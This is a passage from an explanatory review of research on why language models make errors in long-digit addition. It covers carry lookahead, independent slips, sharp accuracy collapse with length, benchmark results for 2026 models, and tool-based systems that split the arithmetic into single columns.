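Both columns fall steadily with length, as they would if slips were independent, so a curve of accuracy against length can't distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would need to compare two sets of sums with the same length and the same number of close carries, spread out in one set and consecutive in the other. If slips are independent, accuracy should be the same on both sets. If the model looks ahead two or more columns, it should make errors only on the second set. If it looks ahead one column, it could fail on either set, but only where a column's own digits sum to 9.

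The table also shows that limited lookahead can explain only part of some models' failures. In tests by Peixu and colleagues, Mistral-7B got about 3 per cent of random 20-digit sums right. A model with one-column lookahead would get 38 per cent right, so at least 35 sums in every 100 must have failed for some other reason. The gap is larger for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) tested on numbers of up to 30 digits in *Don't Train It, Write It*. When it answered at once, Qwen got at most 2 per cent right at every length from 17 digits up, while a model with one-column lookahead would get 44 per cent right at 17 digits.

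Tests on random sums also missed a limited lookahead in the same study. An AI agent, Claude Code, gave two Qwen2.5 models extra attention heads and MLP neurons so that they could add in a single pass. All ten resulting adders scored 100 per cent on 3,000 random sums. But the agent reported that each adder can fail when five to eight consecutive columns each sum to 9, with the number depending on the adder. The chance that 3,000 random sums include even one run of five such columns is only about one in four.

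Jelassi and colleagues had earlier linked failures to carries directly. In one encoder that solved 57 per cent of 20-digit sums, almost all the failures involved at least three carries, with at least two of them in a row. But more than 98 per cent of random 20-digit sums meet both conditions, so this is weak evidence that carries caused the failures. Two carries in a row also needn't form a chain, since each column may produce its own carry, as in 77 + 77. Further carries, or longer runs of them, made no difference. This result is more informative, because if each carry brought its own risk of error, sums with 12 carries should fail more often than sums with six.

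### A sharp drop without carries

Independent slips and a fixed lookahead both predict that each extra digit lowers accuracy by about the same proportion. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found a sharper drop. They gave models three repetitive tasks, including addition, with tools switched off. Accuracy stayed high up to some length and then collapsed. They describe the curve for tasks of length N as

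accuracy = exp(−β N α^(N − 1))

Here β is the error rate per step for the shortest tasks, and α measures how much that rate grows with each additional step. If α is 1, errors are independent and accuracy falls exponentially. The fitted values of α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10, and the exponential curve was rejected for all 19 combinations of model and task. Other curves with a similar bend fitted about as well, so the results support the bend but not this particular formula.

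One of the other tasks, which had no carries, was to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of a 13-letter alphabet, wrapping around from the last letter to the first. The table shows the length at which each model got half of the problems right.

| Model | Letters | Digits in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 |
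| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 |

The same collapse appears in both tasks, and it comes much earlier in the one without carries, so carries aren't necessary for it. Errors in tracking position in a long string could cause it in either task, but Hou and colleagues didn't sort the errors by type.

Their result can be reconciled with Bie and colleagues' finding that carry errors are independent. Bie and colleagues tested independence and estimated p only on sums with 15 close carries, so the errors could be independent within each sum while p rises with the length of the numbers. Or carry errors could occur at a constant rate while misalignment becomes more common, as Peixu and colleagues found in Mistral-7B. A mixture of easy and hard sums can't explain the bend, because it would make accuracy level off at long lengths instead of dropping faster.

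The experiment's design may also have exaggerated the bend. Hou and colleagues put ten problems in each prompt, so a test of 300-digit sums required about 3,000 digits of answers in one reply. They widened their error bars because answers in the same reply tend to be right or wrong together, but separating the effect of a sum's length from that of the reply's length would require giving the model one sum at a time.

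### Models from 2026

Newer models have since replaced these, and they can add far longer numbers when allowed to reason first. In October 2026, Mohsenvand (*Sketchpad*) gave ten language models 20 sums at each of five lengths, with up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer combined. The paper doesn't mention any tools. The table shows results for seven of the models.

| Model | Correct at 10, 30 and 100 digits, of 60 | Correct at 300 digits, of 20 | Correct at 1,000 digits, of 20 | Failures that ran out of tokens |
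|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 9 of 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 | 18 | 2 | 17 of 21 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 6 | 0 | 17 of 37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 | 0 | 0 | 47 of 50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38 | 1 | 0 | 59 of 61 |

GPT-6.1 Sol made three mistakes in sums with a total of 28,800 columns. Most of the other models' failures on the longest sums came from running out of tokens, not from carry errors. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had between one and 637 incorrect digits. A single wrong digit could be a carry error, while hundreds suggest that the model dropped or repeated a digit and shifted the rest. Mohsenvand doesn't classify the errors, and seven errors are too few to estimate what share are due to carries.

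Evidence is more limited for current models that answer immediately. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.5 on short arithmetic problems without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 98.5 per cent of four-digit multiplications right, and 100 per cent when the numbers from 1 to 100 came before its answer as filler. Long multiplication involves larger carries than adding two numbers does, so GPT-5.5 can evidently handle some difficult carries without writing them down, though this doesn't show that it could do so across 50 columns.

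Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, compared Gemini 3 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings on 44 kinds of number problem. More reasoning raised accuracy on unusually long inputs from 63.4 to 85.0 per cent but lowered it on ordinary ones from 92.5 to 86.4 per cent. These scores pool many tasks, so they don't show how much addition improved. At the lowest setting, the model used no hidden reasoning but wrote an average of 169 tokens, enough for some visible working, so the scores may not measure how well it answers without intermediate steps.

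Smaller models don't always benefit from writing out the steps. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested open models on sums of 5 to 35 digits. At 35 digits, one model got 26 per cent right when it answered directly and 14 per cent when it worked step by step. The study also had models apply a written rule to one column at a time. In one case the new carry was right in only 49.4 per cent of steps, about what a model would score by always giving the same carry. The rule supplies the incoming carry at every step, so limited lookahead can't have caused these errors. In Dalton's tests of Olmo 3, the final version often failed to finish when it wrote out the steps, and only 63 of 128 six-digit problems had a completed answer both with and without steps.

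Most of these difficulties disappear when a model can run code. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it usually added the numbers in a short Python script. It still made some mistakes, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result incorrectly.

In Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, a conventional program lines up the columns and a language model does the arithmetic. For each column, the program gives a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the two digits and the incoming carry. There are only 242 possible combinations, including blanks, and after training the model was right on all of them, so the system can add numbers of any length if the program works correctly. Sketchpad solved all 100 sums in the comparison, while the original model solved none. With the program, the model no longer has to align digits or look ahead, and it also had to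 learn the column sums, so the improvement doesn't show how much each of these three contributed to the original failures.
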